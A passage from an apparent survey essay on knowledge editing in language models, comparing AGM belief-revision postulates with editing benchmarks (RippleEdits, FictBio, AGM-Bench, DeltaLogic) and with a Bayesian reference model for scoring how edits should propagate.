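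Extensionality compares two edits that word the request differently, whereas a paraphrase test makes one edit and rewords the question. Success and Closure together require the edited model to believe the new sentence and every sentence equivalent to it, which is what the paraphrase test checks. Two copies of a model, edited with equivalent requests, could pass every paraphrase test and still violate Extensionality, for instance if only one of them forgot when the Tower opened. Some paraphrases also aren't logically equivalent to the original sentence. "The Tower is in the Italian capital" is equivalent to "The Tower is in Rome" only for someone who believes that Rome is the capital of Italy.

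Closure covers only what follows from the edited model's own beliefs. To test Closure alone, the tester should ask the edited model which country Rome is in and check whether it places the Tower in the same country. Many ripple questions also concern consequences that are only probable, which Closure doesn't cover.

Some postulates have no counterpart among the measures. Benchmarks usually score answers one at a time, but a violation of Consistency involves at least two answers. No editing benchmark appears to test Superexpansion or Subexpansion, which relate learning two things at once to learning one of them. None appears to test Extensionality either, if we take it to be about requests.

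### A principle to support locality

The usual test edits contradict the model's beliefs, so Inclusion and Vacuity don't constrain the result. Even the forgetful agent, which keeps only the edit and its consequences, satisfies all eight postulates. On an editing benchmark it would score 100 percent for efficacy and paraphrases, but zero for locality, because it would no longer believe that Paris is in France. It would also fail on portability, because it would no longer believe that Rome is in Italy and so couldn't infer that the Tower is there. AGM permits this loss of unrelated beliefs, so some further principle is needed to justify the locality score.

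Hansson's relevance postulate for belief bases is a good candidate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement, it restricts what an agent may lose when it gives up a sentence $p$. Write $B$ for the base and $B \div p$ for what remains of it:

$$\text{If } q \in B \text{ and } q \notin B \div p, \text{ then some } B' \text{ has } B \div p \subseteq B' \subseteq B,\; p \notin Cn(B') \text{ and } p \in Cn(B' \cup \{q\})$$

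In words, the agent may drop $q$ only if some part of the old base contains everything the agent kept and doesn't imply $p$ until we add $q$. A contraction satisfies this condition and the base versions of Success, Inclusion and Extensionality exactly when a selection function generates it.

Core-retainment also limits losses, but it is more lenient because it doesn't require $B'$ to contain everything the agent kept. Suppose an agent explicitly believes that the Tower is in France, that the Tower is not in Italy, and that Rome is in Italy. To accept the edit that the Tower is in Rome, it stops believing that Rome is in Italy and keeps the belief that the Tower is not in Italy. Core-retainment would let it also stop believing that the Tower is in France, since that belief and "Rome is in Italy" together rule out the edit. Relevance forbids this, because once the agent has given up "Rome is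 in Italy", the belief about France no longer conflicts with the edit.

Under the Levi identity, an agent revises its beliefs by first giving up the denial of the new sentence. To apply Relevance to the Rome edit, we therefore take $p$ to be "The Tower is not in Rome". The table adds a belief about the Louvre to the usual four.

| Old belief | Smallest set of old beliefs that includes it and rules out the edit | What may happen to it |
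|---|---|---|
| The Tower is in Paris | This belief alone | Must go |
| The Tower is in France | This and "Rome is in Italy" | May go |
| Rome is in Italy | This and "The Tower is in France" | May go |
| Paris is in France | None | Must stay |
| The Louvre is in Paris | None | Must stay |

Testers can therefore choose locality questions about explicit beliefs that belong to no smallest set of beliefs ruling out the edit. The forgetful agent fails this test. But Relevance permits an agent to lose both "The Tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", so entrenchment is still needed to decide between them.

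Inclusion is also stricter when applied to a base. The Rome edit contradicts the model's old beliefs, so adding it to a closed belief set yields every sentence, and the edited model can't violate Inclusion. Adding it to a base of five sentences yields only six. If the edited model now believes that the Louvre is in Rome, it violates Inclusion, because that belief is neither one of those six sentences nor a consequence of the ones it kept.

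The tester still has to decide what is in the base. Suppose the base also contains "The Tower and the Louvre are in the same city" as an explicit belief. Together with "The Louvre is in Paris", this belief rules out a Tower in Rome, so Relevance now allows the agent to give up the Louvre's location in Paris and conclude that it is in Rome too. A tester who counts that change as a locality failure assumes that the model believed the sentence about the two landmarks only because it knew where each one was.

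### Evidence from edited weights

RippleEdits, a benchmark that Roi Cohen and co-authors released in 2023, tests the consequences of an edit. Its roughly 5,000 edits come with questions about facts that follow from the new one, facts that combine it with others, and facts about the same subject that should stay the same. Some edits add a second object to a relation, such as another sibling, and the benchmark checks whether the model still gives the first. These checks are among the few editing tests where Vacuity applies. Cohen and co-authors found that weight-editing methods often failed to change related facts consistently, and that a simple baseline, putting the new fact in the prompt, did best.

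In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) wrote such questions automatically. They took 1,000 prompts from each of two editing datasets, MLaKE and MQuAKE, and looked up the people and places in them in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Removing the prompts they couldn't match left 831 from MLaKE and 961 from MQuAKE. A program searched the DBpedia data for regularities, and a language model turned the resulting rules into questions that take several steps to answer. They edited three sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The table shows some of the MLaKE results, scored from 0 to 100 by how much the words of each answer overlap with those of the expected answer.

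| Method | GPT-2 size | Questions about the edited fact | Questions written from rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Medium | 16.36 | 8.67 |
| ROME | Large | 10.23 | 6.08 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Medium | 15.18 | 0.90 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Large | 24.58 | 0.45 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | XL | 17.15 | 0.63 |
| Knowledge Neurons | XL | 1.34 | 14.26 |

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues conclude that ROME and fine-tuning do not carry edits through to their consequences, and that Knowledge Neurons, which changes individual neurons, does better. Their scores only weakly support either claim. Even the best edited model gave exactly the right answer to only 7.57 percent of questions about the edited fact, and a model that hasn't learned a fact can't draw conclusions from it. So reasoning from the new fact can hardly explain why Knowledge Neurons scored higher on the consequences. More likely,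 the unedited model could already answer some of these questions. One sample question asks for the astronomer Carl Sagan's occupation and expects the answer "author". Moteu Ngoli and colleagues do not report the unedited models' scores, which would settle this.

The rules are often generalizations with exceptions. In one example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and the benchmark requires her husband's nationality to change too, because spouses typically share citizenship. Hobson's second husband was John Profumo, the British secretary of state for war in the early 1960s. Someone who learned that Hobson was Australian would have almost no reason to doubt that Profumo was British. Closure doesn't call for the change, since "spouses share citizenship" is not a logical truth and no sensible agent believes it holds without exception.

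*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence, because most of the edits worked when tested directly. The edited model was Qwen3-32B, which can reason before it answers. The paper's FictBio dataset contains realistic changes, such as a company's new chief executive or headquarters, but replaces the real people with invented ones about whom the model has no prior beliefs. Portability questions require the model to use the new fact as a step, as in "Who is the wife of the UK Prime Minister?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without step-by-step reasoning.

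| Method | Edit success: direct | Edit success: reasoning | Locality: direct | Locality: reasoning | Portability: direct | Portability: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 76.3 | 88.6 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 80.7 | 83.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 17.5 | 85.9 | 92.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100 | 96.5 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 83.5 |

Whether ROME satisfies Success depends almost entirely on whether the model reasons before answering. Even without reasoning, its score fell from 90.3 to 37.7 percent when Gao and colleagues reworded the question. Locality improved with reasoning for all three weight-editing methods, probably because the edit was no longer affecting the answers. The unedited model scored 97.0 on locality, so a method that does nothing would score best on this measure. Gao and colleagues made all the edits together, which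 puts ROME at a disadvantage because it was designed to edit one fact at a time. But MEMIT is designed to edit many, and its portability was hardly better.

Edited models can learn to draw consequences from a new fact, though. In Gao and colleagues' own method, Gemini 3 writes a background story around each new fact. The unedited model then lists related facts it already knows and combines them with the new one into questions, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by the new executive?" One copy of the model answers with the story in its prompt. A second copy, which usually sees only the question, is trained to reproduce those answers. The second copy scored 93.8 percent on portability when it answered directly and 94.4 percent when it reasoned first. When it was trained on rewordings of the direct question instead of multi-step questions, it scored 88.7 and 92.0 percent, so much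 of the gain on these edits came from the stories and the training method.

### Evidence from new information in the prompt

Other researchers do not change the weights. They state premises in the prompt, change them, and check whether the model changes its conclusions. The premises form an explicit belief base, so the tester knows exactly what the model has been told to believe.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) uses 2,400 synthetic scenarios to test seven models on Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and a condition called Preservation. All seven satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion, which the benchmark describes as minimal change, and Preservation, which it describes as the stability of unrelated beliefs. These descriptions differ from the standard AGM meanings. In AGM, an agent can violate Inclusion only when the new information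 is consistent with its old beliefs, and it does so by adopting beliefs that don't follow from the two combined. Preservation usually means the half of Vacuity that forbids losing old beliefs in such cases. Testing whether unrelated beliefs survive a contradiction requires something like Relevance.

*AGM-Bench* also tests repeated revision, which the Darwiche–Pearl postulates cover, by presenting new information in several steps. Models kept information that a later step had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Extra reasoning may help a model work out the consequences of one change without helping it keep track of which beliefs are still current.

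The two kinds of error can trade off against each other. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) tested about 30 models on a benchmark called Belief-R and found that those good at updating their conclusions often did worse when no update was needed. A benchmark that includes only cases where an update is needed would give a high score to a model that updates too easily.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) separates these errors. Each episode gives a model some premises and a claim, and asks whether the claim is true, false or uncertain. It then changes one premise in one of four ways and asks again. In AGM's terms, adding support for the claim calls for expansion and Closure, adding a fact that defeats it calls for revision, and removing its support calls for contraction. Adding an irrelevant fact tests Vacuity.

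Dhanda built 100 episodes from two datasets of logic problems and ran 20 or 30 of them on four small models, comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the three possible answers. Inertia is the share of episodes in which the model kept its old answer when it should have changed it. Over-flipping is the share in which it changed its answer when it should have kept it. Both measures count only episodes where the model's initial answer was right.

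| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of episodes | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Right before the change | 30% | 66.7% | 65% | 95% |
| Right after the change | 40% | 46.7% | 45% | 85% |
| Inertia | 40% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Over-flipping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Answered "uncertain" after the change | 100% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Qwen3-1.7B was right every time Dhanda added support for the claim and wrong every time Dhanda removed support for it or added a defeating fact. It could expand its beliefs but not contract or revise them, a difference that an overall accuracy score would hide. The smallest model always answered "uncertain" after the change, so it was right when support was removed only because "uncertain" was then the correct answer. These results show that the errors exist, but they can't be used to rank the models, because with 20 episodes one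 answer changes the accuracy by five points. All four models are also far smaller than the strongest current ones.

Language models can be inconsistent even before they are edited. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five logically equivalent questions, using double negation, contrapositives and similar rewordings. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the base questions correctly but scored 60.3 percent on consistency across the rewordings. If an edited model fails a paraphrase test, the tester should therefore check how often the unedited model fails on reworded questions about facts it knows.

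### What prompts can show about weights

Adding a premise to the prompt is very different from changing the weights. When Dhanda removes a premise, the model can reread the remaining premises and start again. If it repeats its old answer, it may do so because that answer is still in the conversation. After a weight edit, the model has no premises to reread and no earlier answer to repeat, so the rate of inertia measured with prompts doesn't predict how often an edited model will give outdated answers.

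Prompts are more useful as a control. A tester can give the request as text to an unedited copy of the model and ask it the ripple questions. If this copy answers correctly and the weight-edited copy doesn't, the model can draw the consequences and the editing method is at fault. If both fail, the model may lack the background knowledge or the ability to reason, and the tester can't learn much about the edit from the benchmark. Gao and colleagues' method depends on this difference. They trained one copy of Qwen3 to answer multi-step questions by imitating another copy that had read the story, so Qwen3 could evidently work out the consequences that ROME failed to produce.

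The control score is not an upper limit for an editing method, because an editor can train a model on consequences the model would never have worked out by itself. Good results with prompts also don't carry over to weights. The models in *AGM-Bench* nearly always accepted new information they had just read, but Qwen3 mostly stopped using facts ROME had written into its weights as soon as it began to reason.

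### Why answer keys are hard to write

To score portability, someone has to write down the right answers, but much of what should change after an edit changes only in probability. Hase and colleagues return to the example of the new species that turns out to be a vertebrate. An annotator needs some zoology to say how likely it is to be venomous, and experts may reasonably disagree about undiscovered species. People are also bad at estimating probabilities. Averaging their answers can misrepresent them: if half the annotators say 10 percent and half say 70, the average is 40, which none of them believes. A majority vote would hide the disagreement, and models trained on majority labels don't learn how people's judgments vary.

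Some statements are too vague to have a definite answer. One dataset used in editing research labels "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true. Hase and colleagues ask whether that includes someone with $20 left after expenses, or $1,000, and whether vacations count as expenses. Another dataset labels "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false. A model that sensibly replied that neither statement is clearly true or false would be marked wrong. Such statements are worse as edit requests, because nobody can work out what follows from a claim without knowing what it means.

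Most test edits replace a truth with a falsehood, which makes the answer key harder to write. When an edit corrects a mistake, the tester can look up the facts that follow from it, and a model that gets them wrong either failed to draw the edit's consequences or holds some other false belief. When the edit is false, the tester has to decide what else would be different if it were true.

False edits are also harder to sustain. On a dataset of deliberately false edits, many as implausible as "The official language of Japan is Swedish", Gao and colleagues' method scored 89.0 percent on portability when the model answered directly but 43.6 percent when it reasoned first. In one case the model's reasoning included the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then described it as "fictional" and returned to the model's earlier belief. Adding the reasoning to the training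 examples raised the score to 83.0 percent. A low score without that training might mean that the model integrated the new fact poorly or that it soundly judged the fact to be false. On FictBio, where the edits were plausible, reasoning did not lower the score.

Testing the correction of real errors would avoid this, but a tester has to find them first. Hase and colleagues point out that models make different errors, so a list made for one model may be useless for another. As models improve, their remaining errors are in subjects such as graduate-level science, where it is hard to find people who can write the answer key. One alternative is to use events that happened after a model's training data ends. These are easy to find, but they test whether a model can learn recent news, not whether it can correct an old misunderstanding. Another is to teach the model an error and then correct it,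 though the result may depend on how the tester taught the error. A third is to compute the answers from a probability model of an artificial world.

### Tests that need no answer key

A tester can check some of the postulates that benchmarks skip without knowing the right answers, because these postulates compare different edits of the same model. To test Extensionality, the tester edits one copy of the model with "The Tower is in Rome" and another with an equivalent sentence, then asks both the same questions about geography, history and engineering. Any difference between their answers violates the postulate.

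This also works for requests to forget something. Uniformity, the base version of Extensionality, requires two such requests to have the same effect if the parts of the base that imply one sentence are exactly those that imply the other. Suppose the base contains "The Tower is in Paris", "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy". A part of this base implies "The Tower is in Paris or in Tokyo" exactly when it contains the first sentence, and the same is true of "The Tower is in Paris". Making the model forget either of these two sentences should therefore produce the same model.

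Superexpansion and Subexpansion can be tested in the same way. Suppose an editor tells a model that the Tower is in Italy, and the model then believes that it is in Rome and so not in Milan. If the editor had instead used the longer request "The Tower is in Italy and not in Milan", the added clause would be something the model already believes after the first edit. The two postulates together therefore require both requests to produce the same beliefs. A model that answers "Turin" after the longer request violates at least one of them.

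Hans Rott found a single condition that replaces both, given the six basic postulates. It is called disjunctive factoring:

$$K * (p \vee q) \text{ is equal to } K * p, \; K * q \text{ or } (K * p) \cap (K * q)$$

A tester can edit one copy of a model to believe that the Tower is in Rome, a second to believe that it is in Milan, and a third to believe that it is in one or the other. The third copy should have the same beliefs as the first, the same beliefs as the second, or exactly the beliefs that these two share. In every case, it must hold any belief that the first two share, which might include that the Tower is in Italy and that its frame is iron.

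Methods such as ROME take a triple with one object, which can't express "Rome or Milan", so this test works only for methods that accept ordinary text. Training also involves randomness, for example in the order of the examples, so two copies of a model edited with the same sentence may answer some questions differently. The tester has to measure that difference first and count only larger differences as violations.

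## Computing the right answers with a Bayesian reference model

Comparing two copies of an edited model can expose an inconsistency, but it can't show what the model ought to believe. To calculate that, Hase and colleagues invented a small world, wrote a corpus of text about it and trained a language model on the corpus from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian reference model to the same corpus. After each edit, they used the reference model's probabilities as the correct answers, so they didn't have to estimate those answers themselves.

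### A world with planted dependencies

The names in the corpus come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Hase and colleagues kept ten relations and paired them so that one property makes another more likely: place of education affects occupation, place of birth affects citizenship, a player's position affects their team, sport affects time zone, and an entity's type affects its country. They picked these pairs because the relations often occur together in Wikidata.

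Each fact appears in ten short sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Hase and colleagues deliberately made the sentences disagree, but at least six of the ten give the right answer. About 20 percent of the facts depend on another fact. For these, the researchers drew the answers from the pattern in Wikidata, so people who went to a school of architecture are usually architects. The other facts follow no pattern, so a model has to memorize them. Other sentences state that a claim is true or false, or join claims with "and", "or" and "not".

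The finished corpus has 100,000 facts and 204 million tokens. The language model has 83 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After five passes through the corpus, the model gave the right answer for more than 90 percent of the facts.

### Turning counts into credences

The reference model learns by counting. It is a Categorical-Dirichlet model, which starts with an imaginary count of 1 for every possible answer, adds 1 for each sentence that gives that answer, and divides by the total. Let $K$ be the number of possible objects for a subject $s$ and relation $r$, $C$ the number of sentences about them, and $c_o$ the number of those sentences that name the object $o$. The credence in $o$ is

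$$P(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + c_o}{K + C}$$

An edit request counts as $n$ extra sentences that all name the new object $o^*$:

$$P(o^* \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + c_{o^*} + n}{K + C + n}$$

The Bayesian model treats an edit request as evidence with a stated weight, whereas most editing benchmarks treat it as certain. Hase and colleagues describe two weights, a fixed 1,000 and the smallest weight that brings the credence in the new object to at least 0.95. All their reported results use the second.

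Suppose the Eiffel Tower could be in any of ten cities, and the corpus has ten sentences about its location. Eight say Paris, two say London and none says Rome. The total count is 20, so the credence is 9/20 = 0.45 for Paris, 3/20 = 0.15 for London and 1/20 = 0.05 for Rome. The edit to Rome needs a weight $n$ with

$$\frac{1 + n}{20 + n} \geq 0.95, \qquad \text{so} \quad n \geq 360$$

The request therefore has to count as 360 sentences, 36 times as many as the corpus contains about the Tower's location. The credence is then 361/380 = 0.95 for Rome and 9/380 = 0.02 for Paris.

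For a downstream fact, the reference model averages over the possible upstream objects $o_u$, weighting each by its credence:

$$P(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} P(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\, P(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

Here $r_u$ is the upstream relation, such as place of education, and $r_d$ is the downstream one, such as occupation. The first factor comes from counts over all subjects. If 80 percent of the sentences about a person's education name Harvard and 20 percent name Yale, each sentence about that person's occupation adds 0.8 to the count for Harvard and 0.2 to the count for Yale. Philosophers call the averaging step Jeffrey conditioning, which extends conditioning to uncertain evidence.

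To work out how the Tower edit affects the Tower's country, assume that the ten cities are in ten different countries, and that the corpus has 90 sentences about the countries of things in each city, all correct. Given that the Tower is in Rome, the credence in Italy is 91/100 = 0.91. Given any other city, it is 1/100 = 0.01. Before the edit, Italy gets $0.05 \times 0.91 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.055$ and France gets 0.415. After the edit, Italy gets $0.95 \times 0.91 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.865$ and France gets 0.03. The edit changes the right answer for the country, and the answer key also gives the confidence the model should have in it.

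### How the edited model compared

Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 edit requests, half agreeing with the corpus and half contradicting it. They made each edit by LoRA fine-tuning, with 40 gradient steps on the request. The added matrices had rank one, the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix, which makes the method very similar to ROME.

The table compares the model with the reference before and after editing. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the reference's current answer. Error is the average absolute difference between the model's and the reference's probabilities. The last two columns cover only the requests that change the reference's answer to the downstream question.

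| | All requests: before | All requests: after | Downstream answer changes: before | Downstream answer changes: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the downstream fact | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| Accuracy on another subject, same relation | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Error on the edited fact | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Error on the downstream fact | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
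| Error on another subject, same relation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The score fell from 97 to 1 percent because the edit changed the right answer and the model almost never gave the new one. The fall doesn't mean that the edit destroyed the model's knowledge. In one example, the edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. In this world, that makes her most likely a politician instead of a Hollywood producer. The model learned the university but did not infer the change in her likely occupation.

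A standard benchmark would have rated these edits highly, because efficacy was 100 percent and answers about other subjects hardly changed. When the model had failed to learn a fact in training, the edit always corrected it, and accuracy on the downstream fact fell only from 100 to 97 percent. These corrections are an easy test, though, because the downstream answer was already right before the edit.

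Hase and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities were coherent. For instance, the probability that the model completes "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with a certain university should equal the probability that it calls the completed sentence true. The scores below are average violations of such rules, so a coherent model would score 0.

| Check, over all requests | Before | After |
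|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence and calling it true | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| "Not" | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| "And" | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "Or" | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model was already incoherent before the edit, and Hase and colleagues conclude that it never learned what the connectives mean. After the edit, only the results of the first check got clearly worse, because the edit raised the probability of the completion without making the model call the sentence true. The checks for "and" and "or" multiply the two claims' probabilities, which assumes the claims are independent. That assumption is reasonable when a claim is paired with a random one, but the laws of probability don't require it.

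The failure to call the edited sentence true has another possible explanation. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, an October 2026 paper, reports experiments in which a model could retrieve a newly learned fact when asked one way but not another, and in which changing only the context recovered it. The edited model may similarly have stored the new university in a way that lets it retrieve the fact only from the completion prompt. It would still be incoherent, but the editor would need a different remedy.

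### What the reference model assumes

The reference credences are exact only given several choices that Hase and colleagues made. They acknowledge that a language model could imitate many different Bayesian models. The Tower example shows which choices matter. Suppose the corpus also has ten sentences that give the Tower's own country as France.

| Reference model | Tower in Rome | Tower in Italy | Tower in France |
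|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated above | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| The edit counts as 1,000 sentences | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Imaginary counts of 0.1 instead of 1, so the edit needs 207 sentences | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| The edit counts as 5 sentences | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Country doesn't depend on city | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| The Tower's own country sentences count too, and the city pattern is worth ten sentences | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

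The prior hardly affects which answer is right, but it does affect the error scores. A language model that exactly reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would give Paris a probability of 0.8 before the edit, while the reference gives 0.45, so the model would have an error of 0.35. The effect grows with the number of possible answers. With 1,000 cities, the reference would give Paris less than 1 percent, and the edit would have to count as 19,170 sentences. Some of the error of 0.23 that Hase and colleagues measured before editing may therefore come from the prior.

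If the edit has a small weight, such as a request that counts as only five sentences, the model still places the Tower in Paris. The weight could therefore express how far to trust a source, in finer steps than credibility-limited revision allows. Choosing the weight that reaches 0.95 prevents this, because every request then succeeds no matter how strongly the corpus contradicts it.

The dependency graph matters more, because Hase and colleagues gave the reference model the same dependencies they had used to write the corpus, whereas the language model had to discover them from the text. They suggest that a future reference model could infer the graph as well, or share evidence between similar groups, such as graduates of Harvard and Yale. The results don't show whether the language model had learned that education affects occupation at all. Its score of 97 percent on downstream facts before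 editing could come from memorizing the sentences about each person. If it never learned the dependency, no edit to one person's university could have produced the right occupation, and the failure would be due to training.

The last row of the table raises the most serious doubt. In the reference model, a person's occupation depends only on their school, and sentences about that person's occupation only add to the counts for the school. This is fine for the Tower, since a city determines its country, but strange for occupations. If you had read ten times that Coates was a Hollywood producer, and then learned that she had gone to a different university, you would probably still believe that she was a producer. In the last row's version of the model, the old answer stays more probable until the general pattern counts as more than about 12 sentences. An edited model that keeps the old occupation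 could therefore be reasoning well.

Hase and colleagues can reply that the reference is right in their invented world, because they drew the sentences about occupations from the pattern for each school. But a reader who saw only the corpus wouldn't know that. So the 1 percent is clear evidence that the edit did not spread along the planted dependencies, but much weaker evidence that the model was irrational. Failures on questions with a certain answer, such as which country the Tower is in, are better evidence of irrationality.

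The reference model also isn't a complete Bayesian agent. It gets its credences about a person's school only from sentences about the school. If an edit said that Coates was a politician, a full Bayesian would raise its credence that she had attended a school that many politicians attend, but the reference model would not. Finally, it updates by conditioning rather than imaging, which treats an edit as evidence about a fixed world. It therefore suits a correction better than a report that someone has since changed schools.

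Comparing the language model's token probabilities with credences also assumes that those probabilities are credences, and Hofweber and colleagues find it unclear what a language model's credences would be. The 83-million-parameter model was trained only to predict deliberately unreliable text, so on their account it probably has no beliefs. The test still measures whether an editing method makes a model's predictions change the way a rational agent's would.

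### Using the model's own earlier credences

An alternative is to compare a model with itself. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, asked whether a model that learns $E$ ends up with the credences it previously had on the supposition of $E$:

$$P_{\text{after}}(q) = P_{\text{before}}(q \mid E)$$

This needs no outside prior or dependency graph, and it automatically allows for mistaken background beliefs, such as the belief that Lugano is in Italy.

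Betz and Richardson trained 60 models on texts in an artificial language in which one can only state which of two items comes first in an ordering of 200. Fifteen simulated authors, each with consistent beliefs, wrote every corpus. To measure a credence, Betz and Richardson hid the word for "before" or "after" in a sentence and read off the probability the model gave to each. To measure a credence given $E$, they put $E$ in front of the sentence.

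Although every author was consistent, the trained models were not. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, an earlier study of language models trained on synthetic text, explains this with a voting paradox. If three authors rank three towers from tallest to shortest as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them say that A is taller than B, two that B is taller than C, and two that C is taller than A. A model that learns each sentence by how often authors assert it then believes all three claims, which cannot all be true.

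The remedy in both studies is self-training, in which the model writes texts that express its own beliefs and trains on them. This made the models more coherent. Betz and Richardson then introduced one sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on, and tried several ways of training on it. They compared credences in three ways:

- The model's credence in $q$ now, against its credence in $q$ given $E$ now. These should match once it fully believes $E$.
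- Its credence in $q$ now, against its earlier credence in $q$ given $E$. This is the test for conditioning.
- Its credence in $q$ given $E$ now, against the same credence earlier. These should match if learning $E$ has left the connection between $E$ and $q$ alone.

When self-training continued with the new sentence included in some of the prompts, the models came to believe the sentence fully, and their other credences moved toward what conditioning required. But the connections between their beliefs also shifted. In the Tower example, a model could make its beliefs fit together by concluding that the Tower is in Italy, or by ceasing to believe that a Tower in Rome would be in Italy. The models made both kinds of change, and Betz and Richardson call them noisy Bayesian agents at most. Runs that looked alike at the start also went very differently, for reasons Betz and Richardson could not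 identify.

Training on the new sentence alone, which is close to what most fact editing does, made the models much less coherent. Mixing the sentence with text that reflected the models' old beliefs was no better. The models kept almost no definite beliefs, and the measures of circular beliefs more than quadrupled.

This standard depends on the model's earlier credences, which may be bad. If the model gave high credence to the Eiffel Tower being in France even on the supposition that it was in Rome, the edited model passes the test by placing it in France. If the earlier credences are incoherent, the target is too. An editor who wants correct answers needs an outside reference, but the model's own credences are the right standard for testing whether the editing method updates the model in line with them. The same edit can pass one test and fail the other because they measure different things.

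### Whether a larger model would do better

Hase and colleagues point out that their model is small and lacks basic logical skills, and that a larger model might be easier to edit successfully. Most of the evidence on larger models concerns information given in the prompt.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models that had only learned to predict text, from GPT-2 to one with about 15 billion parameters. One prompt concerns a person's favorite author, and the evidence $x$ is that the person prefers reading social observers. This should favor Jane Austen over Shakespeare. For two candidates $c_1$ and $c_2$, Bayes' theorem requires

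$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

Imran and colleagues measured each probability in a separate prompt and compared the two sides over 6,460 combinations. The correlation between them rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest model. But correlation ignores scale, and every model's credences moved too little. The largest model's credences moved about 0.48 times as far, in log odds, as its own likelihoods required. If that ratio held for evidence that should raise the model's credence that the Tower is in Rome from 0.05 to 0.95, the credence would rise only to about 0.47.

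Newer models can do much better when they reason. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments. The prompt stated the prior and all the relevant probabilities, so an exact Bayesian answer existed. Without reasoning, all five models they tested ended up giving the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points below the Bayesian reference. With reasoning, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters matched the reference. In a harder version that needed numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the simulation's output, but it matched the reference once it could run code.

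This tests calculation more than belief, because the models were given every number they needed. Someone who edits a model's weights supplies none of these numbers. Another experiment by Filbry and colleagues is more relevant to editing. They asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above two different thresholds, and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss. When each question had its own chat, a Dutch book was possible in more than half the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Testers normally question an edited model in separate chats, so some incoherence would appear even without an edit.

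Real evidence is harder to update on than stated probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 16 experimental results and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 usually ranked true hypotheses above false ones, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than those from always answering 50 percent. The paper measures the weight of a piece of evidence by how far it moves the model's log odds. By this measure the models overreacted, and the order of the evidence affected their conclusions.

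Overreaction here is compatible with the weak updates that Imran and colleagues found, because they compared each update with the model's own likelihoods, while Igoe and colleagues compared it with how often hypotheses turned out true. A model can overestimate how much an experiment matters and still update less than that estimate requires. There is also evidence of a more basic failure. When a Bayesian agent draws its next observation from its own predictions and learns from it, its credences may change, but the expected change should be zero. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes this as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning when the order of the data doesn't matter, and cites controlled experiments in which modern models violate it.

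A larger model would probably reason better about an edit it could read in its prompt, but there is little reason to expect the same fine-tuning to work better in its weights. Gao and colleagues' results are evidence against it. Qwen3 has nearly 400 times as many parameters as Hase and colleagues' model, yet it answered only 3 percent of portability questions correctly after editing with ROME.

### Why gradient steps need not approximate conditioning

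If a model can hold coherent beliefs, some setting of its weights must correspond to accepting the new fact and everything it implies. Hase and colleagues doubt that a few steps of fine-tuning would find those weights, and comparing a gradient step with Bayesian conditioning shows why.

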